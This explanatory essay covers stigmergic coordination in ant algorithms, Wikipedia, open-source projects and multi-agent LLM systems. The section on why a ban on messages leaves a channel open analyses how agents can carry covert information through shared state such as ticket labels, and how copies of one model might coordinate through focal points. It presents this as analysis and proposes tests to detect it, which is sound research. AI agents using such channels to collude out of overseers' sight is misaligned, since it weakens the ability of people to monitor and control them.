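Suppose four cities, A, B, C and D, are at the corners of a rectangle. AB and CD are 3 kilometres long, BC and DA are 4, and the diagonals AC and BD are 5. Every road starts with τ = 10, and α = β = 1, ρ = 0.5 and Q = 112, values chosen to keep the numbers simple. For an ant at A, the road to B has a weight of 10/3, or 3.33, the road to D has a weight of 10/4, or 2.5, and the road to C has a weight of 10/5, or 2. The ant goes to B with probability 3.33/(3.33 + 2.5 + 2), or 0.43.

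Suppose one ant travels 14 kilometres around the rectangle, A–B–C–D–A, and deposits 112/14 = 8 on each of its four roads. A second ant travels 16 kilometres along A–B–D–C–A, crossing both diagonals, and deposits 112/16 = 7 on each road. Before these deposits are added, evaporation halves the old pheromone from 10 to 5.

| Roads | Left after evaporation | First ant adds | Second ant adds | New τ |
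|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB, CD | 5 | 8 | 7 | 20 |
| BC, DA | 5 | 8 | 0 | 13 |
| AC, BD | 5 | 0 | 7 | 12 |

In the next round, the weights at A are 20/3 for B, 13/4 for D and 12/5 for C, so an ant there goes to B with probability 0.54. The chance that an ant starting at A completes the shortest tour, in either direction, rises from 44% to 51%. It rises only because some roads now have more pheromone, without any ant telling another which tour was better.

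AB and CD gained the most because both tours used them. Bonabeau and colleagues describe such shared pieces as building blocks of good solutions. They explain that the method struggles when a great many roads are equally likely to belong to a good tour, because pheromone cannot distinguish between them, and that other methods did better on problems generated uniformly at random.

Unlike real ants, simulated ants remember the cities they have visited, know the length of the next road and usually deposit pheromone only after finishing a tour, when the program can measure its quality. Setting β to 0 makes them choose roads by pheromone alone, which is closer to what real ants do, but the algorithm then performs worse. Its designers also made pheromone evaporate faster than is biologically plausible, because otherwise the search settled too early on poor tours. Bonabeau and colleagues list typical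 settings of α = 1, β = 5 and ρ = 0.5.

Dorigo and Stützle report in *Ant Colony Optimization: Overview and Recent Advances* that Ant System matched other general-purpose methods on maps of up to 75 cities but could not compete with the best programs designed for the problem. Several later improvements addressed lock-in. In MAX–MIN Ant System, only the best ant deposits pheromone, and τ must stay between a lower and an upper limit. The upper limit restrains a popular road, and the lower limit ensures that ants always have some chance of trying an unpopular one again. In Ant Colony System, each ant slightly reduces the pheromone on a road it has just used, which encourages the others to try different roads in the same round.

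Decay is especially useful when the problem changes during the search. Bonabeau and colleagues describe AntNet, which uses ant-like agents to direct traffic through a communications network. Agents reinforce the directions they followed, but only weakly if they met congestion, and old reinforcement fades. In a simulation with a sudden surge of traffic, AntNet carried as much data as the best competing method, with much shorter delays. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle report proofs that MAX–MIN Ant System and Ant Colony System eventually find an optimal solution, but these proofs don't establish how long that takes.

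### How fast a mark should fade

The choice function can show how the rate of fading affects the outcome. Suppose ten ants a minute cross a bridge with two equal branches, each leaving one mark. The total number of marks then settles at ten times their mean lifetime in minutes. With k = 20 and n = 2, one branch can keep a lead only if the total is above 40. The last column of the table below gives the chance that an ant tries a newly added branch when all the marks are on the old one.

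| Mean lifetime of a mark | Total marks | Eventual split of traffic | Chance of trying a new branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 20 | 50% and 50% | 20% |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 80% and 20% | 8% |
| 30 minutes | 300 | Over 99% and under 1% | 0.4% |

At two minutes, the marks disappear before enough accumulate, so the colony cannot stick to one branch. At thirty minutes, nearly all the ants agree, and hardly any would discover a better branch that appeared later. The exact figures depend on a simplified model, but any system of fading marks has the same trade-off, because slower decay preserves the group's errors along with what it has learned.

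The best evaporation rate depends on how quickly the surroundings change and how many agents use the trail. In ant colony optimization with ρ = 0.5, only 3% of a deposit remains after five rounds, which suits a network whose traffic changes constantly. With ρ = 0.01, half of it remains after 69 rounds, which suits a fixed map on which evidence should accumulate. If only one ant a minute crossed the bridge, marks would have to last ten times as long to sustain the same trail.

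Responding more strongly to marks involves a similar trade-off. *Solving the Towers of Hanoi* (2013), which compared ants with a slime mould, proposes that ants have the stronger positive feedback. This would help them converge more accurately on the shortest path but leave them more constrained by their network's history.

Whatever the rate, decay removes marks that nobody renews, whether or not they are correct. A correct mark can vanish because nobody has needed it lately. A mistaken mark can last indefinitely if everyone who follows it reinforces it. Faster fading would remove it only if some followers stopped renewing it, which requires them to check the result for themselves, as the ants did when a feeder's sugar solution became weaker.

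## Why a ban on messages leaves a channel open

Agents that cannot message each other still share the environment they work in. If one agent could have left a ticket in any of several states, another agent that sees the ticket's state learns something about the first agent's choice.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to stop a program from leaking its user's data. His list of possible leaks included any storage that the program can write to and another program can later read.

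### How much a ticket can carry

Suppose each ticket on the programmers' board has one of four statuses, along with five labels that can each be on or off. A ticket can then be in 4 × 2⁵ = 128 states. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, and seven such answers can pick out one of 128 states, because 2⁷ = 128. An edit that can put the ticket into any of its states therefore carries at most 7 bits.

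Agents can often coordinate with less information than a sentence holds. One bit can show whether somebody has taken a task, and seven bits can identify one of 100 prices. A board with 50 seven-bit tickets holds up to 350 bits at once, and a file of text or code can hold so much that its capacity hardly limits what agents could exchange.

In practice a ticket carries less than the maximum. The status normally has to match the progress of the work, so the programmer in Lisbon can't choose it freely. Errors reduce the amount further. Suppose other people sometimes switch labels before her colleague in Auckland looks, so that each label has a chance p of being wrong. Information theory gives the capacity of one label, in bits, as

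1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The table below assumes that the status always reaches the reader intact and contributes 2 bits.

| Chance that a label is wrong | Bits per label | Bits per ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 7 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 4.7 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 2 |

At 50%, the labels are no more informative than coin tosses. The figures are averages over many edits, and agents could reach them only with an agreed way of correcting errors.

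Delay reduces how much information he receives mainly when new edits replace old ones. If she edits the ticket every ten minutes and he looks once an hour, he sees only the last of six edits, so at most 7 bits an hour reach him instead of 42. A board that keeps a history would give him all 42 bits, but later. Late information can still be useless. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (Paredes García, 2026) describes software agents that coordinate through a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Several agents may try to claim the same open task because none has yet seen the others' claims. One succeeds, and the rest pay a fee without getting the task.

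Counting states also leaves out what the reader does with them. *Axiomatic Shared-Medium Coordination for Stigmergic Systems* (Paredes García, 2026) offers a general model that includes the reader. The medium has a state m, and an update rule determines how each action changes it. An observation function Oᵢ gives what agent i can see of the state, and a response function Rᵢ gives what the agent then does. If the medium fades, another function weakens the traces between actions.

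In this model, two states are interchangeable if every agent responds to both in the same way. Suppose the programmer in Auckland either tests a ticket, takes it over or leaves it alone. For him, the 128 states fall into three groups, so at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of the ticket's contents can affect his next action. Paredes García proves that a simplified description of the medium preserves the agents' responses if and only if it merges only interchangeable states.

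An operator could therefore remove labels that no agent acts on from a board. But each remaining distinction changes what some agent does, so anyone who can edit it can influence that agent. Removing such a distinction would close part of the channel but disrupt the work that depends on it. The theorem applies to agents that always respond to the same view in the same way. Language models choose partly at random and may remember earlier states, so the groups would be less clearly separated for them.

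### Witsenhausen's problem

Capacity shows only that agents could pass information through their work. A problem that the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968 shows why they might gain by doing so. A system starts at a random position x₀, and two controllers move it in turn, with the aim of bringing it to zero:

x₁ = x₀ + u₁

x₂ = x₁ − u₂

The first controller sees x₀ exactly and chooses the move u₁. The second sees x₁ plus random noise and chooses u₂, without learning x₀ or u₁. An engineer has to find the pair of rules with the lowest average cost, where the cost is

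k²u₁² + x₂²

Only the first controller is penalized for moving. It knows the position exactly, while the second observes it with added noise of standard deviation 1. The starting position follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Researchers usually compare rules at σ = 5 and k = 0.2.

A linear rule multiplies whatever a controller sees by a fixed number. *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) recounts that linear rules are optimal in similar problems where the second controller also has the first one's information. Here they do badly. The best linear rules have an average loss of 0.960, only slightly better than the 25/26, or 0.962, that results if the first controller does nothing.

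Witsenhausen found a pair of rules with a much lower penalty. The first controller moves the system to +5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. The second controller's rule relies on this, so it only has to distinguish +5 from −5, and noise causes an error about once in 3.5 million trials.

Suppose x₀ is 3.2 and the noise is +1. If the first controller does nothing, the second sees 4.2, estimates the position as 4.04 and leaves an error of 0.84, for a penalty of 0.70. Under Witsenhausen's rules, the first controller moves the system up by 1.8 to reach 5, for a penalty of 0.04 × 1.8², or 0.13. The second sees 6, takes the position to be 5 and brings the system to zero. The first move lowers the total penalty because the second controller can recognise the new position through the noise. Anyone who saw only that move would think it was a mistake, because it pushed the system further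 from its target.

| Rules | Cost of the first controller's moves | Cost of the remaining error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear rules | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Witsenhausen's two positions | 0.404 | 0.00002 | 0.404 |
| Eight positions | 0.135 | 0.032 | 0.167 |

The first controller makes shorter moves when it has more positions to choose from. With eight positions, Kron, Gattami and colleagues reached a cost of 0.16692, the lowest known at the time (*Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, 2012). Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous obtained 0.16693 by another method (*General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, 2025).

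Kron and colleagues' program started with a second controller that did nothing, improved one controller's rule while holding the other's fixed, and then alternated between them. It first penalized moves heavily, at k = 3, and gradually lowered k to 0.2. The fixed positions appeared when k reached about 0.4 to 0.6. The program was not told to look for signals, but by only reducing a shared penalty, it produced a first controller that signals through the state and a second that reads the signal.

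Lu and Li have since proved exactly when linear rules are best. Linear rules are always best if σ is at most ½. For larger σ, they are best only when k is at or above a threshold that approaches 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5, the threshold from their formula is about 1.98, far above the benchmark's k of 0.2. Kron and colleagues probably saw the positions appear so much later because the savings just below the threshold are too small for a numerical search to find.

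Grover and Sahai (2010), in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, argue from earlier results that the core difficulty remains even if the controllers have an external channel between them. The incentive to signal through the state may therefore exist with or without a ban on messages.

Witsenhausen's controllers have one advantage over separately built agents, because one designer chooses both rules. Kron and colleagues' program usually ended with either seven positions, one of them at zero, or eight, depending on its random samples, and the two kinds of solution performed almost equally well. If two engineers ran the program and got different kinds of solution, then combined the first controller from one with the second controller from the other, the second controller would be designed for positions that the first never used.

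### How a trace gets its meaning

Agents without a common designer need some other way to interpret what they find in the shared environment, and the task often provides one. An entry named "login page fails on phones" means much the same to everyone who works on that page, and agents can understand a failing test without agreeing on signals beforehand.

When the task offers no guidance, people may settle on a choice that stands out. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where in New York they would go to meet someone if neither could contact the other. Many chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, at noon. Such a choice, called a focal point, works because each person expects the other to find it obvious. AI agents that are copies of one model might coordinate in the same way, since their shared training is likely to make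 the same choices stand out.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (November 2026) tested this idea in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*. Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner without earlier contact or a chance to agree on a method. In their game Cat & Dog, one player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, must guess which from behind a wall. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also quit for a point or less.

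The light carries one bit, which is all Bob needs, but nothing in the game determines whether "on" means the cat or the dog. Partners who had agreed on a code would always score 10, but strangers do best by removing the wall for a guaranteed score of 5.

Five models each wrote programs that could play both roles. The researchers then combined Alice from one program with Bob from another.

| Who plays Alice and Bob | Average score |
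|---|---|
| The same program | 9.75 |
| Programs from separate runs of one model | 2.41 |
| Programs from different models | −0.51 |

Pairs of programs from the same model did better than mixed pairs but still fell short of the 5 points they could have guaranteed themselves. Their advantage over mixed pairs is uncertain because the standard errors are 2.40 and 1.04. Results also varied widely between models. Separate runs of Gemini 3 Pro scored a perfect 10 together, while separate runs of Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.50, though each figure is based on only three pairs of programs. The gap between same-model and mixed pairs was wider in a ten-round game with the same structure, where same-model pairs averaged 76 points out of 100 and mixed pairs 25.

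Hayler and colleagues also had models choose each move directly, without writing a program, and told some of them that their partner was an identical copy. This should have helped if copies find the same choices obvious. Instead, GPT-5.2 playing Alice removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75% before. In the rest, it turned on the light for either animal, so Bob could not use the light to tell the animals apart.

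Newer models were not consistently better at recognising that they had no agreed code. When the researchers let them reason at length, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 74% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 11%. A shared instruction to avoid arbitrary codes was more reliable. In a small test, all pairings of four models given this instruction scored exactly 5.

Names gave the programs a common code in some games. In one card game with two equally good codes, programs from different models independently matched letters to numbers in order. As a result, they averaged 9.53 points out of 10, the same as programs from one model. A similar habit failed in Cat & Dog. Some programs put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they matched the cat with the light being on. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matched the cat with the light being off. In German the order of the animals would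 reverse, since *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

Focal points can also conflict. In another game, the players could meet at the lever with a slightly higher reward or at one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the higher reward.

Agents that meet repeatedly can build a code through use. In a harder version of the ten-round game, Alice pressed buttons without knowing which signal each would show Bob, so matching names in order could not work. Grok 4.1 Fast, choosing its moves directly and playing with a copy of itself, averaged 82 points, and GPT-5.2 averaged 77. Always revealing the answer would have earned 50. But Grok 4.1 Fast and its copy had averaged −0.75 in single rounds of Cat & Dog.

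A message ban is therefore likely to hinder arbitrary codes most when agents meet only once. Agents on a software project may come across each other's traces hundreds of times. They also work with tickets and files that have meaningful names, which Cat & Dog deliberately leaves out.

### Following a trace or acting alike

Copies of a model may also act alike without reading each other's traces. Two of them might give a file the same name, or set the same price, because each would have done so alone. An observer who sees only the matching results could mistake this for coordination.

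Paredes García's definition of ledger-state stigmergy excludes such cases because it requires the state of the ledger to trigger the action. In the general model's notation, a researcher can test this by changing the medium from m to m′, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether Rᵢ(Oᵢ(m′)) differs from Rᵢ(Oᵢ(m)). Since language models vary from run to run, the researcher would compare how often each action occurs under m and m′ over many trials.

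Suppose two copies of a model choose a date format for the same program, and the second copy matches the first in 80 of 100 trials. A researcher then hides the first copy's files, and the second still chooses the same format 75 times. If both copies prefer that format anyway, hiding the files could hardly have changed the result, even if the second copy follows them when it can see them. So the researcher restores the files but changes their date format to one that the model almost never chooses by itself. If the second copy adopts the unusual format in 70 of 100 trials, it is closely following the trace in the files.

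Altering a trace can expose an influence that removing it would miss. Biologists used the same method when they altered unfinished wasp nests. A substitute trace also avoids leaving an empty board, which an agent may take to be broken and respond to by changing its behaviour. Whether researchers alter or remove a trace, they have to find every other trace of the same fact, because deleting a card marked "done" achieves little if the agent can still see the finished code. Comparing behaviour under the original and changed traces is especially useful when agents don't know others are present, because they may never mention another agent in their actions or reasoning.

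Altering the trace shows whether the reader depends on it, but the trace may still carry no information about what the writer knew. In Hayler and colleagues' study, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, playing Alice, turned on the light whichever animal it saw. Playing Bob, it guessed "cat" when the light was on and "dog" when it was off. Switching the light off by hand would change Bob's guess, but Bob learns nothing about the animal from the light because Alice turns it on either way. To test whether information passed between two agents, a researcher therefore has to vary both what the first agent knows and the trace the second one reads.

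## How people coordinate through wikis and code repositories

People who write an encyclopedia or a program together can talk as well as read each other's work, so it is hard to tell how much of their coordination depends on traces. Wikis and code repositories make this easier to study because they keep records. A wiki is a website that its readers can edit. Wikipedia stores the past versions of each article and gives the article a talk page, where editors discuss it. Open-source projects, which publish their code for anyone to reuse, often archive their mailing lists and bug reports as well as the code. Researchers can therefore look for discussion behind a finished piece of work.

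### A sentence in an encyclopedia

*Stigmergy in Open Collaboration* (Zheng, Mai and colleagues, 2023) traces the edits to one sentence in Wikipedia's article on the computer game *Myst*. An anonymous editor had added the sentence, which gave 2 May 2009 as the date of the game's iPhone release and 700 megabytes as its size. It repeated something already in the article, cited no source, got the size slightly wrong and wrote the date in a different style from the rest of the article. Four other editors worked on it over the next 34 hours.

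A newcomer added a second release date for the game, 22 April, which seemed to contradict the first. An editor called Islander worked out that the developer had released the game on 22 April and that it had reached Apple's store on 2 May. She explained this in the article but couldn't find a source, so she added a "citation needed" tag. Another newcomer supplied a link to a YouTube video, in the wrong format. Within 30 minutes David Fuchs, one of the article's main contributors, added a correctly formatted link to the official website. The second newcomer came back within 40 minutes, tidied his edit and added another source in the right format.

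Nearly all of these steps depend on work traces, since each editor saw a flawed sentence and changed it. The tag is a marker trace. The newcomer apparently learned the citation format from Fuchs's correction, judging by the order of the edits.

Similar traces guide editors when an article is new. It is often a stub, a few sentences long, with a label inviting readers to expand it. The short text is a work trace and the label is a marker. If somebody makes the article worse, another editor can revert the change by restoring an earlier version. The restored text is also a work trace, but editors often attach a reason, which is a message to the person whose edit they removed. If that person disagrees, the two can argue on the talk page or keep reverting each other, which Wikipedians call an edit war.

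### A bug in a chat program

Gaim was an open-source chat program written by volunteers. In July 2002, a user reported a security problem. Howison and Crowston reconstructed the repair from the project's archives in their working paper *Collaboration through superposition*. A patch is a set of changes to the code, which its author would probably submit today as a pull request. The last column of the table shows what most likely prompted each step.

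| Step | Time since the last dated step | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A user reports the bug | – | The program's behaviour (work trace) |
| A developer tries to diagnose it | 1 day | The report (marker trace) |
| Another contributor writes a patch | Undated | The report and the diagnosis (marker trace and conversation) |
| The developer seanegan reviews the patch and adds it to the shared code | 20 days | The patch (work trace) |
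| seanegan adjusts the repair | 11 days | The new code (work trace) |
| The developer chipx86 rewrites it | 2 days | The new code (work trace) |
| seanegan moves it to another branch, a parallel version of the code | 1 day | The finished repair (work trace) |

The repair took about five weeks. Language mattered most at the start, because people may not notice a security problem until someone tells them about it. A bug report is also close to conversation, since someone writes it in sentences for others to answer. Once the patch was in the shared code, the developers could respond to the code itself, and one of them completely replaced another's repair.

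A contributor could write a patch without permission, but someone with access to the shared code had to accept it. That decision depended on both a trace of the work and the reviewer's authority.

### Do edits prompt more edits?

Zheng and colleagues chose the *Myst* sentence because it illustrates the process well. To study many articles at once, they reasoned that if edits prompt further edits, they should bunch together in neighbouring parts of an article on neighbouring days. They divided each article's history into cells, each covering one day and a tenth of the article's length, and counted the edits in every cell. They then calculated a statistic called Moran's I:

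I = (N/W) × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the number of edits in cell i, x̄ is the average over all N cells, wᵢⱼ is 1 if two cells are neighbours and 0 if they aren't, and W is the sum of those weights. I is near 0 when edits fall at random and rises towards 1 as they bunch together. Suppose a short article receives six edits in six days, all in the same place. If three come on day 1 and three on day 2, I is 0.5. If the second three come on day 4 instead, I is −0.4.

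The researchers took the history of Wikipedia's articles on Apple and its products from 2001 to 2017, removed edits by bots and dropped articles with fewer than 30 edits. In the remaining 2,275 articles, the value of I averaged 0.107 and was above zero in 98% of cases. The researchers then compared articles, controlling for age, popularity, topic, the number of editors and the share of reverts. When an article's I was 0.1 higher, editors spent about 16% longer on it, or roughly two extra minutes each, and its odds of having a higher quality grade were 68% greater.

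A product launch can draw many editors to an article at once, even if none of them responds to the others. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on 671 articles about ancient philosophy, which is seldom in the news. The association with time spent was more than 50% stronger than in the Apple articles, and the association with quality was slightly stronger. Of the Apple articles, 82% had never contained a cleanup tag such as "citation needed". The associations were, if anything, a little stronger in those articles, so editors don't seem to need tags to find where work remains.

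The study's evidence that edits bunch together is much stronger than its evidence for why they do. Wikipedia publishes who edited an article but not who read it, so the researchers couldn't know what an editor had seen beforehand. An edit war would also produce bunching, as would one person saving several changes in an evening. Because the study measures participation by the length of editing sessions, that person would raise both measured bunching and participation without responding to anyone else. The result for quality doesn't have this problem, but it is modest. Adding I to the other factors raised a measure of how well they predicted quality from 0.196 to 0.217, and the number of different editors had a much larger association with quality.

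### Programmers who left no discussion

Bolici, Howison and Crowston (2009), in *Coordination without discussion*, looked directly for conversation in Howison's reconstruction of 103 tasks from two similar chat programs, Gaim and Fire, covering about two months of each project. Howison had searched the code, release notes, mailing lists, forums and bug reports for everything that contributed to each task.

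In 83 of the tasks, only one person had written code. In the other 20, two or more programmers had to make their work fit together, and the researchers expected to find plenty of discussion, but they found it in only six. In one of the remaining 14, a developer posted a patch for two bugs, and a few days later chipx86 replaced it with a better one, commenting "This looks much better". In another, two developers of Fire changed the code for sending files 31 times in 25 days without any recorded discussion.

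The missing discussion might have taken place in chat, since both projects were making chat programs and the researchers had no logs of the developers' chats. They thought heavy use of chat unlikely because the developers rarely mentioned it. But when they returned to the two projects in *Stigmergic coordination in FLOSS development teams* (2016), they quoted a chat between two Fire developers, so at least some conversation happened outside the archives they had searched.

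The content of that chat nevertheless supports their account. One developer mentions a change he made to the program and asks whether the other noticed it, which suggests they expected to follow each other's work through the code. Another important Fire developer told the researchers that the system storing the code was the most important channel for most tasks. The 14 silent tasks are therefore reasonable evidence that programmers can coordinate through code, but poor evidence of how often they do so without talking.

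### Building in layers

The 83 tasks with a single programmer also required coordination, since each change had to work with code that other people had written. Howison had experienced this during more than four years as a volunteer on BibDesk, a program for managing academic references. The project had 13 listed developers, about five of them consistently active. In one task, he worked alone for about 20 hours over three days to add a new column to the program's display, and told the others only when he had something to show them. The founder then explained how to fix a sorting error.

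Howison and Crowston call this way of working superposition, after the way layers of rock build up. Each change uses only what is already there and is useful as soon as it is finished. It may also make possible something that nobody had in mind. In 2003 BibDesk's founder wanted the program to subscribe to lists of publications on the web, but the work was too much for his free time. He added the feature in 2007 and found it much easier than he expected, because other developers had meanwhile written most of the necessary code for their own purposes.

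The same pattern appeared in Fire and Gaim. In Howison and Crowston's slightly different count of 106 tasks, about 80% had a single programmer and the average task took less than a week. Developers often agreed that a difficult request was desirable and then left it alone, sometimes for months, until a change elsewhere made it easy to implement.

Their model of a volunteer's choice explains why waiting can be sensible. Let U be the value of a new feature to the volunteer, p the chance of finishing it in the time available and B the value of doing something else. Working alone is worthwhile if

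U × p > B

If the feature needs two people working at the same time, both must finish and their parts must fit together. With θ as the chance that each avoids a misfit, the condition becomes

U × (p₁ × θ) × (p₂ × θ) > B

If p is 0.8 for both and θ is 0.9, a solo task has an 80% chance of success and a joint task has a 52% chance. The only downside of waiting is the delay, and in the meantime somebody else's work may turn the volunteer's joint task into a solo one.

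A company with a deadline could hardly wait four years for a feature, and some projects never become easy. BibDesk's founder also planned a version 2.0, which would be largely rewritten and no longer built around the old file format. The other developers agreed to stop adding features to the existing version in the meantime. But the new version wasn't good enough for daily use, and they gradually went back to improving the old one. Version 2.0 was never released. Over the years, developers added most of its planned features to the old version through small changes, but BibDesk kept its old file format.

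### Growing beyond discussion

*Stigmergic Collaboration* (Elliott, 2006) argues that traces explain how Wikipedia could become so large. Members of a small group decide what to do by talking, and Elliott cites earlier work that put the upper limit for such groups at about 25 people. Twenty-five people form 300 pairs, but 25,000 form more than 312 million, so they can't all get to know and negotiate with one another. They don't have to on a wiki, where a newcomer can improve a page without introducing herself or asking what the others want. Elliott accepts that most wiki pages have some discussion attached and that it may be essential to the community, but he regards it as secondary to the writing.

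Traces matter even in groups below the threshold of 25, since BibDesk's handful of developers relied on them heavily. Members of a very large group usually work on different things. For example, only five people edited the *Myst* sentence. Wikipedia must have grown partly because it has millions of places to work, most of which attract few people at a time. Kittur, Lee and Kraut point out in *Coordination in Collective Intelligence* that where many people do work in the same place, their tasks can depend closely on one another, so extra editors increase the work needed to coordinate as well as contributing labour.

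Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut examined those costs in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds in Wikipedia* (2008). They distinguished explicit coordination, in which editors plan an article by communicating, from implicit coordination, in which a few editors structure the article by doing most of the work. Adding editors improved an article only if they coordinated suitably. Unlike communication, implicit coordination helped more when an article had many editors. This supports Elliott's view that discussion becomes less workable as a group grows. It also suggests that a large crowd does best with a small core of people whose work the others can follow, a less egalitarian picture than his.

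Kittur and Kraut found that both kinds of coordination helped most while an article was still taking shape. *Life-cycle Changes in Modes of Coordination in Wikipedia Articles* (2018) adds that, in higher-quality articles, explicit coordination seems to follow work done without discussion. Perhaps editors need a draft before they have much to discuss. Lanamäki and Lindman (2019) describe Wikipedians who came together to work on one article, then collaborated on others and came to see themselves as a group.

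Conversation is especially useful when the work doesn't exist yet. When Fire's developers wanted to combine two of its components, they discussed the plan and its timing on a public mailing list. Bolici and colleagues explain in their 2016 paper that programmers can easily see from the code what is already there, but can learn little from it about what somebody else is writing on her own computer or intends to write next month. People also need to talk when they disagree about the aim. Elliott's example of discussion is the talk page for Wikipedia's article on Israel, where an editor can see what the others have written and still object to it.

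### Is every shared document stigmergic?

Elliott suggests applying the term "stigmergy" to "many types (if not all)" of communication on the web, and Parunak remarks that few human institutions would fail to qualify. Used this broadly, the term no longer distinguishes reading someone's work from reading their messages, since an archived email is also a lasting change that others can detect.

Bolici and colleagues' 2009 paper includes emails and forum posts among the traces that developers leave. But if an email is a trace, a task with a long email discussion is as stigmergic as one with none, and the 14 tasks without discussion are no longer special evidence of stigmergy.

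One episode in Fire shows how hard it is to separate direct communication from coordination through the code. A developer called gbooker saved some code with a note that the feature would be ready once a certain change was in place. Four hours later, jtownsend made that change. The 2009 paper counts the note as direct communication, "a polite request for work", and so places the task among the six with discussion. The 2016 paper uses the same episode to illustrate how the code itself can coordinate developers. Both readings are reasonable, because the note was a marker trace that anyone could read and also a message to the one person likely to act on it.

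Zheng and colleagues object that earlier research treated any editing without explicit communication as stigmergic coordination, and so could not distinguish a high degree of it from a low one. The absence of explicit communication also doesn't establish that the editing was coordinated at all, because two people in an edit war respond to each other's traces as much as two people improving a sentence do.

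The term "stigmergy" is more useful in a claim about how a particular trace changes what its reader does. For example, a researcher could test whether editors add sources sooner where they see a citation tag by showing the tags on some randomly chosen unsourced sentences and hiding them on others.

### When traces are enough

People can rely on traces most easily when one person can finish each piece of the work. Programmers often try to divide work this way by using modules, parts of a program that depend on each other as little as possible. But Howison and Crowston found that most patches in BibDesk involved more than one module. Modules may have reduced how much code a volunteer had to understand, but a layer, by definition, relied only on existing code. Most layers were also useful without further additions.

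The next person must also be able to see what has changed. The 2016 paper recommends small changes with a single purpose, because a large contribution that does several things at once (programmers call it a "code bomb") is hard to understand. It also warns against using access controls to hide parts of the code from developers, since they could then no longer follow and adjust to each other's changes. Programmers may discover a conflict within seconds by running the changed code, while encyclopedia editors have to notice contradictions by reading.

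Finally, acting without asking is reasonable only if mistakes are easy to undo. Wikipedia can let strangers edit the *Myst* article because anyone can restore the previous version, and in the Apple articles reverts made up only about 2% of edits on average. Gaim's developers could likewise replace a repair if a better one came along. A new file format is harder to withdraw once people have saved their documents in it, so developers have good reason to agree on it first. Easy reversal also means that continuing an edit war takes little effort. If each editor already understands what the other wants and rejects it, the traces they leave won't end the war.

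## AI agents that work through a shared repository or board

Computer scientists built programs that coordinate through a shared medium long before language models could write code. One early design, the blackboard system, comes from Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition program whose developers described it in 1980. Its modules specialised in sounds, syllables, words or phrases, and did not message each other. When a module could improve on the guesses in a shared data structure called the blackboard, it posted its own there for the others to use. A scheduler decided which module ran next.

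In 1985 David Gelernter introduced Linda, which lets programs share a "tuple space". A tuple is a short list of values, such as ("task", 17, "open"). Any program can add, read or remove a tuple. Two programs can never remove the same tuple, so a program can claim a task in a single step by removing its tuple.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) lists the blackboard as one of three classic ways to coordinate problem solvers, along with direct messages and an agent that mediates between the others. Designers have revived the blackboard several times for AI agents. Some of these versions still rely on a control agent to decide who acts or which request goes on the board, as Mao, Gu and colleagues point out in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026). Other designers use no controller. They tell the agents which repository, file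 or task list they share and let them work out the rest from what they find there.

### One round of work

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes a simple version of this approach. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 AI agents to write a compiler, which translates a program's source code into instructions for a processor. The agents all ran the model Claude Opus 4.6 and could communicate only through a shared repository. No agent was in charge, and each repeated the same round of steps.

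| Step | What the agent does | What the other agents can then see |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Looks through the code, the progress notes and the claimed tasks | Nothing new |
| Claim | Adds a small text file named after the task | The task is taken (marker trace) |
| Change | Edits its own copy of the code | Nothing yet |
| Test | Runs the tests and, if stuck, notes which approaches failed | The notes, once it uploads them (marker trace) |
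| Merge | Fetches the others' changes, combines them with its own, uploads the result and deletes the claim file | The new code (work trace) |

Git, the program that stores the repository, prevents two agents from claiming the same task. If both add a file to claim it, Git accepts the one that arrives first and rejects the other until the second agent fetches the latest version. That version shows the second agent that the task is already taken.

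After an agent merges its changes, its session ends and a new one begins with no memory of it. The new session has to learn what to do from the code, notes and tests, so an agent depends on its own earlier traces as much as on other agents' traces. Carlini therefore spent most of his effort on the agents' surroundings. He made the tests print only a few lines, because long printouts crowd out information the model needs. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added automatic checks to block such changes.

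The agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks, over nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000. It could build the Linux kernel, though it relied on GCC, an existing compiler, for one step.

### A repository as the only coordinator

Carlini chose the goal and the tests himself, but in a product that people already use, somebody also has to find out what needs doing. Jiang and Lysenko (2026), in *Instant Software Factories*, studied about 30 agents that maintained a program for applying security patches and also worked out what needed doing. Each agent had a standing objective, such as finding bugs or speeding up the tests. It started on a schedule, read the project's page on GitHub (a website that hosts repositories and their lists of reported issues), did one limited task and stopped. Agents that hunted for bugs filed issues, and other agents answered them with pull requests.

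After the agents arrived, merged pull requests rose from 2.2 to about 35 a day. On one sampled day, each merge cost about $17. The operators introduced the agents over 11 days and changed their instructions 16 times, so the rise doesn't show how much the shared board contributed. There was also no version of the group with a coordinator for comparison.

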